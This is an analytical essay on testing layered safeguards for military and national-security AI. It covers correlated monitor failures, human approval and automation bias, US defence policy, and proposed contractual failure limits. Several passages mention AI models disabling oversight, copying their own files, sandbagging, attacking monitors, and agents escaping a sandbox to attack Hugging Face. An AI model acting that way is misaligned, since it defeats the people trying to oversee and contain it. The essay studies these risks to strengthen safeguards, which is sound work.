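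A single correlation figure can also hide the worst cases. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one number could represent a tendency to fail together that varies by input. He and Yu acknowledge that their pairwise estimates may miss joint failures that appear only among three or more model families. They claim that no change can bypass the gate if the gate and its keys are secure, but they don't claim that every approved change is safe.

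### Which differences matter

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) argues that a system should measure how failures cluster and not rely on labels such as the provider's name. Labels can still help engineers decide where to look for shared weaknesses:

| Difference between layers | Weakness it may remove | How the layers can still fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A disguised request fools every language model | Both mechanisms rely on the same wrong data |
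| Training data | The models have the same gaps | Different collections contain much of the same public text |
| Supplier | One company's faulty update affects every layer | Both suppliers use the same base model or data centre |
| Information received | One layer lacks a fact it needs | Every layer reads the same falsified log |
| Authority to stop | A monitor raises an alarm but can't block anything | Every monitor depends on the same enforcement point |

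A difference in mechanism is probably the most valuable, because clever wording has no effect on a program that only compares labels. But even such a program can share a weakness with a monitor. If a clerk wrongly labels a restricted intelligence report as unrestricted, access-control software will release it to the summary assistant, and the monitor won't compare the assistant's drafts with it. To remove the monitor's dependence on labels, the agency could have it check every draft for signs of a human source.

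A shared enforcement point also limits what extra monitors can achieve. If a gateway fails to block 0.5% of the drafts that the monitors flag, at least 0.5% of dangerous drafts get through, even with a hundred perfect monitors.

### How to measure joint failure

Testers should run every layer on the same set of known violations, even when the first layer has already blocked a case, and record each layer's result on each case. In normal service, the second layer may receive only what the first lets through, so the logs don't show which violations both would have missed.

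If the first filter misses 100 of 1,000 violations, the second filter's miss rate on those 100 is the useful figure. In the example at the start of this section, that rate would be 83%, not 10%. The test also needs cases that people designed to defeat the whole system, because an attacker will look for one method that gets past every layer.

Measuring how often two guardrails fail together takes about as much testing as measuring any other equally rare failure. Less testing would be needed if their failures were independent, because their failure rates could then be multiplied. But Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high reliability. Two guardrails with 3,000 clean trials each therefore do not support a claim that both fail together only once in a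 million cases. If both were tested on the same cases, the results support a joint failure rate of about one in 1,000, the same as for either guardrail alone.

A layer with a proof can add more confidence, because it fails only if one of the proof's assumptions is false. Engineers then have to ask whether the conditions that make that assumption false would also defeat the other layers.

### What extra layers cost

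Each layer adds software that can contain faults, so redundancy can make a system less reliable, as Knight and Leveson point out. People may also take less care with each part if they expect the others to catch its mistakes. In the 1980s, some supporters of using multiple versions of a program argued that developers could save on testing, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail from hobbyists.

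Layers also take time. He and Yu's panel took a median of 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. That is acceptable for a change to a database but too slow for a vehicle that needs a check every tenth of a second.

If any layer can block an action, false alarms accumulate. Five filters that each wrongly block 0.5% of legitimate requests could together block up to 2.5%. The operator could require two filters to agree before blocking, but then a miss by either one would let a violation through. In the earlier example, that would raise the miss rate from 8.3% to 11.7%, which is worse than one filter alone.

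Disagreement between layers is most useful when stopping is safe. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the results differed. A missile defence system has no comparable safe state, because holding fire may let the missile through.

Layers that look separate may also share an off switch. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the classifiers could not help when the sandbox failed. On an F-16, a failed mission computer would also disable the ground collision system that might otherwise save the pilot. He and Yu accept that emergencies may require overriding their panel, and they want strong checks on who can do so and a record of every override. An override that bypasses all the reviewers at once is itself a shared cause of failure, so an agency could design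 it to suspend the AI reviewers but leave simple limits in force, such as a ban on deleting the last backup.

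## Does human approval make the system safer?

A human reviewer is the layer least like an AI model, so they may notice errors that every software layer has missed. But they may also trust the system too much, or overrule it when it is right. Human approval therefore prevents some errors and causes others, and how many of each depends on the reviewer's training, the time available for review and how often the system is wrong.

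### Where the person stands

US policy says weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. That could describe several arrangements. An officer in charge of the logistics agent described earlier might approve every order, watch the orders go out and stop a bad one, or read the log at the end of the day:

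| Arrangement | What the person must know | Time needed | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | What the system proposes, on what evidence, and what would make it wrong | As long as the check takes, while the action waits | Nothing happens without consent |
| Watches and can intervene | What the system is about to do, and what normal behaviour looks like | Noticing, deciding and stopping must all fit in before the action takes effect | Only if the stop control works on an action already under way |
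| Reviews afterwards | What the system did and why, from a complete record | Hours or days | None over past actions, but the person can suspend the system |

If the officer leaves the room, an agent that needs approval waits, but one under supervision carries on. An agency that moves from approval to supervision to save time is therefore also letting the agent act when nobody is paying attention.

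Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes a list of conditions for real supervision that includes trained operators, enough time to act, and adequate information about the target, the system and the context. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military fields a system. That is probably too strong, since training and staffing can change later. But if a screen shows only a location and a confidence score, training cannot give the approver the missing evidence.

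### Who follows wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds to look at each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

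People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge encourages overconfidence in AI and that more knowledge corrects it.

These figures include changes made after good advice as well as bad. The participants also did little better than chance in five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 right when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, so the study is better evidence of who takes advice than of how often advice causes mistakes.

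*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same test to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of civilians' answers changed to follow it, after adjustments for differences such as age and practice scores.

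That is encouraging, but military training may not explain all of the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common, and the cadets knew more about AI.

Both groups probably rejected correct advice much less often than the roughly 45% of trials that Kahn and colleagues report. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine versions of a round, about 524 easy rounds would include advice, and they count 516 trials. Their count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping a correct answer in those trials isn't a rejection of advice.

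The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Relying more on tested systems is sensible, but in this experiment the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description. An exaggerated claim about testing could therefore make a well-trained approver less careful.

Other experiments with military staff found more distrust than deference. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a realistic copy of an AI targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tended to be averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, but explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices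 on the Battlefield?* reports that people in Australian simulations of battlefield choices sometimes seemed to give the AI's information no weight.

Distrusting the system doesn't make someone a good approver. A person who rejects half of all recommendations without distinguishing good ones from bad will stop half of the wrong strikes, but also half of the justified ones.

### Does the pair do better than either alone?

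*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how much results normally vary. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

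The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
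| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, approvers will help most with decisions they could make well without the AI. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help reviewers, made no significant difference on average.

An average score can still hide the decisions that matter most in a high-consequence deployment. A reviewer who wrongly overrules 20 minor recommendations and stops one attack on a hospital has lowered the system's accuracy but may have made it much safer. Probably few of the experiments tested a case like this. They also ended in 2023, so the AI models they used are old.

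### What a survey task leaves out

The cadets finished the survey in about 12 minutes, so it couldn't show how people behave after six hours on watch. They also worked alone and in no danger, and their mistakes couldn't kill anyone. In a real crew, colleagues may catch a mistake, and commanders may press for speed.

Two features of the study's design may have made participants seem more careful than they would be in service. They gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but an approver often sees the recommendation first and has to find a reason to disagree. The advice was also wrong far more often than a working system's would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate. A crew that has seen 1,000 correct identifications in a row may hardly check the next one.

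The survey didn't measure errors of omission either, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. These may be the most important errors for someone supervising an automatic weapon or agent. But the survey may underestimate some trained crews, who know their equipment far better than a cadet knows an imaginary adviser.

### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot, the US Army's air defence system, can identify aircraft and missiles by itself. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. The Navy's Aegis system has similar modes, but the two services used them very differently.

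*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the Army's approach to the Patriot missile defence system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said that training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot had also performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews a reason to trust it.

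During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a target that the system had misidentified. Breaking Defense reported that the F-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control.

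The crews had a difficult job because real targets were rare. In the first 30 days, Patriot might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks amid 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Two of Patriot's 11 launches mistakenly shot down allied aircraft, which is nearly one in five launches but a tiny fraction of the 41,000 sorties.

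The Navy relied more on human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

But in 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. They would have spared the airliner if they had relied on Aegis, even though doubting Patriot might have saved the Tornado and the F-18 in 2003.

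These cases can't show which service had the safer policy, because the wars, threats and numbers of decisions differed. People also disagree about what caused the accidents. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) places much of the blame for both the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents on how the military buys and develops software. If that is right, better-trained approvers would have solved only part of the problem. The cases do refute the claim that a person with authority to refuse will stop a mistaken attack.

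### How many cases can one person check?

A reviewer who needs two minutes per case can handle 240 in an eight-hour shift without a break. If a filter produces 5,000 alerts a day, the agency needs about 21 reviewer shifts. With two hours of each shift set aside for breaks, handovers and difficult cases, it needs 28. Both figures assume that alerts arrive steadily. If 1,000 arrive in one hour, the agency needs about 33 reviewers working at the same time to clear them within that hour.

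An agency with fewer people can review some of the alerts properly or all of them quickly:

| Reviewer shifts | Share reviewed at two minutes each | Time per alert if they review all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | All | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 48% | 58 seconds |
| 5 | 24% | 29 seconds |
| 2 | 10% | 12 seconds |

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer recognises 90% of real violations with two minutes per alert, but only 50% with 29 seconds. Five reviewers who rush through every alert stop half of the violations. If they take two minutes per alert, they can review only a quarter of the alerts, and they stop only 22% of the violations if the system lets the rest through. If the system blocks unreviewed requests instead, only 2.4% of the violations get through, but about 3,800 requests, nearly all of them legitimate, are still waiting at the end of the day.

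Rushing reviews is the easiest choice to hide, because the log will still show that a person approved every case. It also leaves no queue, so managers may not realize they need more staff.

Reviewers may check alerts less carefully even when there are enough reviewers. If about ten of the 5,000 alerts are real, each of the 21 reviewers sees a real one about every two shifts, and it is hard to stay attentive when almost every alert is a false alarm.

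AI can add to this load faster than an agency can hire. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that in a 2025 US Air Force experiment, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Kahn and colleagues' West Point study describes an Army unit in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, a targeting aid, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. This saves a lot of labour, but it also removes many people who might have noticed a mistake.

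### Why keep a person at all?

The strongest practical reason for human approval is that people can recognise errors no designer expected. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in the same Air Force series, the AI sometimes proposed bad or nonsensical options that people had to catch. A person can also look for information the system doesn't have. If a message tells the logistics agent to send pumps to a different depot, an officer can phone to ask whether there has been a flood.

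Approval also makes somebody responsible. Investigators can ask an officer why she approved a strike, and if she knows they will, she has a reason to check it first. But this works only if she has the evidence and the time to refuse. Blaming someone who had 12 seconds per case would be unfair and would leave the staffing problem in place.

The standard commanders set can matter more than the approver's care, because an approver who carefully applies a loose standard will still approve many mistaken targets. Kahn and colleagues think Israel's use of Lavender, an AI system that suggested targets, reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They think early reports that personnel had only seconds to check each target were probably wrong.

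Human approval is most useful when decisions are few, allow time for review, and fall within the approver's expertise. It is a poor main defence when someone must review thousands of similar alerts, and it is too slow for steering a vehicle.

### What a signature proves

A named approver supports an existence claim, that the system has an approval step. A trustworthy log of the approver's name, the time and what was on the screen can also support an operation claim, that the step took place before the action. The log doesn't show that the approver understood the case or would have noticed a mistake.

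A claim about how well reviewers catch errors needs a test with planted errors. Managers mix known errors into the normal work, and a separate block stops any that a reviewer approves. For targeting, they would do this in exercises. If reviewers catch 270 of 300 planted errors, their miss rate is about 10%. If they catch all 300, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%. With 21 reviewers, each would see only about 14 planted errors, too few to measure one person's miss rate precisely.

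Errors planted to test reviewers should look like the AI's real mistakes, which are often plausible. They should also be rare, because reviewers who expect one bad case in 20 will probably look harder than those who expect one in 500. Managers also need to count how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. They should compare results by time of shift and number of cases, because a detection rate measured on a quiet morning may not hold during a crisis.

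A good detection rate supports a rate claim only with evidence of how often the system proposes something harmful in real use. Human approval alone can't support an impossibility claim, because the person may approve a harmful action.

Testers should also run the same cases with the AI alone and the reviewer alone. If the AI makes fewer harmful mistakes without the reviewer, the agency may still want the reviewer's signature so that somebody is responsible, but it shouldn't count it as a layer of protection.

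## What evidence do defence rules demand?

US policy requires human judgement over the use of weapons, but it doesn't state how many of a system's errors the human has to catch. The Pentagon must also test autonomous weapons and give them ways to stop, but no general rule limits how often they may fail. For most other AI in national security, the administration scrapped the existing rules in June 2026 and ordered new ones.

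### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, was last updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Designers must build weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An officer could claim to meet this requirement by approving every shot or by giving a group of drones an area and a time limit.

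The directive is more specific about tests. Engineers must verify that they built the weapon to its specification and validate that the specification suits the intended use. Testers then try the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt their tactics to it. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and stop or request operator input if it can't. Runtime assurance can enforce those limits.

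After a software change, engineers must retest to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. This partly addresses the problem that updates cause for a service record.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They judge whether the evidence is good enough, but the directive sets no acceptable failure rate. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can waive their review, but not the legal review.

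### What falls outside the directive

The directive covers only weapons, one of the four kinds of deployment described at the start. It does not apply to a chat assistant, a logistics agent or software that recommends targets but is not part of a weapon. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so an agent that the military built to break into enemy networks would not need the senior review, even though agents with that kind of skill carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

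Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review but still need the tests. They include operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit that description. Their record of shooting down friendly and civilian aircraft is a reason to doubt that defensive weapons need less scrutiny.

The disagreement over definitions that Tan describes therefore affects how much evidence a programme must produce. Suppose a drone picks a target and fires unless its operator objects within five seconds. It looks autonomous because it can attack without further human action, but its developers might call the five-second chance to object a form of approval and try to avoid the senior review.

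### The overdue revision

On 19 May 2026, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told a Senate subcommittee that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief reported that he cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. He said that policy should account for the different levels of risk in uses such as mine-hunting drones and space-based interceptors that might hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. The subcommittee's chair, Joni Ernst, noted that the budget request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had risen from $225 million to $55 billion in a year.

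Sorting weapons by risk would make sense. A drone that finds a mine can usually wait for a person to decide what to do, but an interceptor with 90 seconds to act may not be able to. The Pentagon could then set numerical requirements for each risk level, as engineers do with safety integrity levels.

President Trump ordered the revision on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

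The Pentagon has begun reorganising ahead of the revision. Vincent reported that its leaders issued the memo with deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

### Rules for other national security AI

NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had prohibited some uses of AI and required agencies to assess, test and monitor high-impact ones. A replacement policy for national security systems was also due on 3 September. Standard test methods were due a month later, but officials only have to publish them "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn what the tests are.

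The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". No language model would meet a literal reading of this definition, because all of them make mistakes. Somebody will have to decide how many failures are acceptable, and the definition does not help with that decision.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This would strengthen an operation claim, since a supplier couldn't quietly replace the guardrail that the agency tested. But a supplier could also prevent use by controlling a filter that can block military requests, so agencies may ask suppliers to remove such filters or hand over control of them.

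Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. At 1,000 trials a day, testers could run 30,000 trials in that time. If none failed, that would support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, provided that someone could check every result and that the trials resembled real use. The schedule therefore allows a useful test of ordinary errors, but probably not a long attack by skilled testers or repairs to the flaws they find.

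The strategy also sets up a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. The Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer a similar power. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reported that the officer may waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, and that the directive covers national security systems. The officer must document the reasons and can't authorise anything that breaks the law or government-wide policy.

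Some Pentagon rules are stricter, including guidance on AI-assisted software development that took effect on 8 September. It treats code written by AI as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Because monitors and backup controllers are software, these records could help investigators trace faults in them. The guidance covers how developers write software, not how an AI system behaves in use.

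### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The most detailed duties are in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress was still negotiating in mid-November. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version with a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. That version's AI provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

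Under the committee's text, operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene in or stop what it is doing. The system must have a fail-safe mechanism that allows manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record which targets it selected and why. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The text would also write the directive's review process into law. The Pentagon can revise a directive on its own, and a board can waive an internal rule, but only Congress can change a statute. The committee did not oppose autonomous weapons, though, and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

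The House version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and fixing their causes. MeriTalk reported that the programme would cover AI across the department, from development and testing to procurement and daily operation. The House version also contains a framework for deploying AI quickly.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, not the AI provisions (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. Staff from the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise on 17 November (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *Defense Readout*). Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

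If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. The AI framework could therefore return even if this bill fails, but the Pentagon has no legal duty to follow it until a bill containing it passes.

### Which claims the duties could support

The duties differ in the evidence they would produce:

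| Duty | Source | Claim it could support | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe with manual control | Senate text | Existence | Evidence that it works in time |
| Monitoring data for controllers | Senate text | Operation | Evidence that the data are accurate and that people act on them |
| Records of target selection | Senate text | Operation | Protection against gaps and alterations |
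| Realistic tests against adaptive adversaries | Directive 3000.09 and Senate text | Performance | A pass mark |
| Reports of incidents | Senate and House texts | Part of a rate claim | The number of uses, and failures nobody noticed |
| No AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Senate text | None by itself | A design that prevents it |

Engineers could satisfy the first duty by fitting a stop button. The button helps only if an operator notices a problem soon enough and the signal gets through enemy jamming. A programme could test both, for example by giving crews 300 simulated faults at random moments and counting how many they stop in time. The Senate text appears to leave details like these to the testers.

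The test duty is the most promising of the six, because an adaptive opponent looks for the weaknesses that random trials miss. But under the Senate text, a system only has to be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". A team that reduced failures from one in 10 to one in 50 could say it had minimised them with the time and money available. Whatever the result, a test report would support a claim about how well the system performed, but it would not show that this was good enough.

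The Pentagon could use the numerical probability scale in its general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. The scale's lowest category for a hazard that has not been eliminated is a probability below one in a million over an item's lifetime. For software, the standard also takes into account how much control the software has, and requires more rigorous work when the software can act without a person. That is reasonable, since engineers can rarely demonstrate such low failure rates for software, but it measures how carefully they worked rather than how often the system fails.

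As with the sandbox escapes of 2026, analysts cannot calculate a failure rate from incident reports without knowing the number of uses. The repository should therefore record uses as well as failures, with the software version and conditions for each.

The texts also differ in what they count as an incident. NSPM-11 defines the response to AI incidents in terms of degraded performance and lost or leaked data, so it might not cover an agent that gets around a restriction and completes its task perfectly. The Senate text's definition is better because it includes unintended behaviour and near misses, which are more common than disasters and can reveal a weakness before anyone dies.

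The nuclear provision bans AI from any decision to initiate a launch or detonation. The ban gives officials a strong reason to keep AI out of the launch system, but only the system's design can show that AI has no path to a launch. The text does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that ban in a separate bill. A person could also still decide to launch because of a false warning from an AI system.

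### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence published its main AI rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. They apply to the ministry's AI in general, from office software to weapons, so they would cover a summary assistant or a logistics agent, which Directive 3000.09 does not. The main parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Project teams must assess each system's ethical risks, and riskier systems need approval at a higher level.

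JSP 936 does not set a single failure rate for all systems either, and one rate would make little sense for rules that cover both spreadsheets and missiles. But British military projects must also follow the ministry's safety rules, which require a team to make a safety case and reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Broadly, the team may stop when further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

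Requiring a safety case is in one way better than requiring a list of features, because the team has to explain why its evidence supports the claim. A reviewer can then ask whether a stop button tested in a quiet laboratory would work under jamming. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft met the formal requirement but missed the main dangers, so the British approach depends as much on capable reviewers with time to object as on the document itself.

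### Who would do the tests

The Senate text makes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking these systems. The director's office oversees realistic tests and reports to Congress. The Arms Control Association reported that the same year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Hegseth had already ordered the office in May 2025 to reduce its staff from 94 to 46.

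Congress had not enacted the new cut by mid-November. A stopgap law was keeping Pentagon funding at the previous year's levels until 11 December. Programmes due to begin in fiscal 2027 generally can't start under that law. NSPM-11 calls for a test range for national security AI, but only if Congress provides the money, so the range may have to wait. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned that the risk of stopgap funding for the whole year had risen.

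A smaller office would not end testing, because the military services also run their own tests and automated tools can do some of the work. But tests against adaptive opponents need skilled people who study each system and keep changing their methods. If there are too few of these people, programmes are likely to rely on the easiest duties, such as installing a fail-safe and keeping a log.

In the Government Accountability Office's survey, officials on three of ten projects could not confirm continuous monitoring, which suggests that the Pentagon has trouble following even its existing guidance. Ten projects are too few to show how common this is across the department, but if nobody monitors a system, its incident reports will miss many failures.

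### The cost of delay

Officials argue that slow approval is dangerous too. In the speech announcing the Autonomous Warfare Command, Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also lists the lagging pace of procurement among the weaknesses that military operations exposed in 2026.

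A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September applies this argument to defences against drones. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim approvals while the remaining paperwork continues. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

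The argument is sound, but it needs numbers. Suppose drones kill two people a month at a base, and a new defence would prevent half of those deaths. Three more months of testing would then mean three more deaths. If there is a 5% chance that the system has a fault that would make it shoot down a transport aircraft with 100 people on board, the expected loss from the fault is five lives, and tests that would find it are worth the delay. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is one life, and the delay would lead to more deaths than the tests would prevent on average. Officials can't make this comparison without an estimate of the failure probability, and early tests are one of the main ways to get one.

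The memo also requires officials to use test results that another service or agency has already accepted, which saves time when the system and conditions are the same. It allows a new safety review after a material change that creates new risk, so a new review for a tougher environment, such as one with jamming, depends on whether officials count that environment as such a change.

Critics want limits that officials cannot waive. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the 2027 bill. The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum does require lawful use and makes commanders and agency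 heads accountable for it, but holding them accountable after a failure does not show that failure is unlikely.

Binding limits need not cause much delay if the threshold is modest and the tests can be run and scored automatically. Delay is a more serious problem for systems that need months of testing against skilled opponents, because the war may change before the testing ends. Interim approval for these systems would be easier to defend if it limited them to uses where they can be stopped safely and set a deadline for completing the remaining tests.

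### Failure rates in contracts

An agency can set a threshold without waiting for Congress or a new directive. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes writing acceptable failure rates into agreements for prototypes. The Pentagon signs many of these agreements under its "other transaction" authority, which exempts them from most procurement rules. Apollo tests AI models for deception and could benefit from more demand for such tests, but the proposal does not depend on who runs them.

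Apollo wants two kinds of test. The first looks for scheming, such as attempts by the model to disable oversight, copy its own files elsewhere or deliberately perform badly. Because these tests can miss scheming, the second kind measures whether the safeguards would contain the model if it were hostile. Agencies would write down the results they expect before testing, which makes it harder to lower the standard afterwards. They would start with unclassified, low-stakes work, and send a system back to the laboratory if it behaved worryingly.

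For instance, a contract could allow a model to try to disable its monitor in at most one task in 1,000, and allow the safeguards to miss at most one attempt in 100. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 tasks without an attempt would support the first limit. For the second, testers could make the model attack its monitor 300 times and check that the safeguards stopped every attempt. If both limits held in service, an attempt would succeed in at most one task in 100,000. The two rates can be multiplied because the second is measured only over tasks in which the model makes an attempt.

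The result would still depend on how closely the staged attempts resembled real ones. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test, and Apollo warned in May 2026 that this awareness can undermine security assessments. Both problems could make the true rate worse than the measured one, so the contract should specify what happens if failures in service exceed the limit. For example, the agency could suspend the system or remove its access to tools until the supplier has found the cause.

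Both versions of the defence bill would affect these agreements. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House version would judge prototype projects by performance, speed and how well they match the capability the military needs. A failure rate could count as part of performance, but a contracting officer in a hurry might look only at whether the system completes its task. The Senate version would require public reporting of these agreements in the same way as other contracts. Outsiders would then know that an agreement exists, but not necessarily what failure rate it allows or whether the system met it.

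## Who can check a guardrail on a classified network?

A contract can set a maximum failure rate, but only someone who can see what happens on the network can check whether the system meets it, and few people can see inside a classified network. The supplier may understand the guardrail without knowing how the military uses it, while the unit using it may not understand how it works. The public usually sees neither the guardrail nor how it is used.

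### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI published its account of the Pentagon agreement on 28 February 2026 and added new terms on 2 March. The company has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI wrote that its set-up would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Four parts of the agreement bear on that claim:

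| Part of the agreement | What it could let OpenAI see | What outsiders can see | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Which models it has supplied, and where they run | OpenAI's description | Existence, and impossibility for models on board a weapon |
| Filters that OpenAI runs and updates | The requests and answers that the filters read | No version, test result or count of alerts | Operation, and performance if OpenAI tests them on military work |
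| Cleared engineers and researchers | Whatever the Pentagon shows them | OpenAI's statement that they take part | Existence of some human oversight |
| Contract terms | Nothing | The passages OpenAI published | None, but they define a breach |

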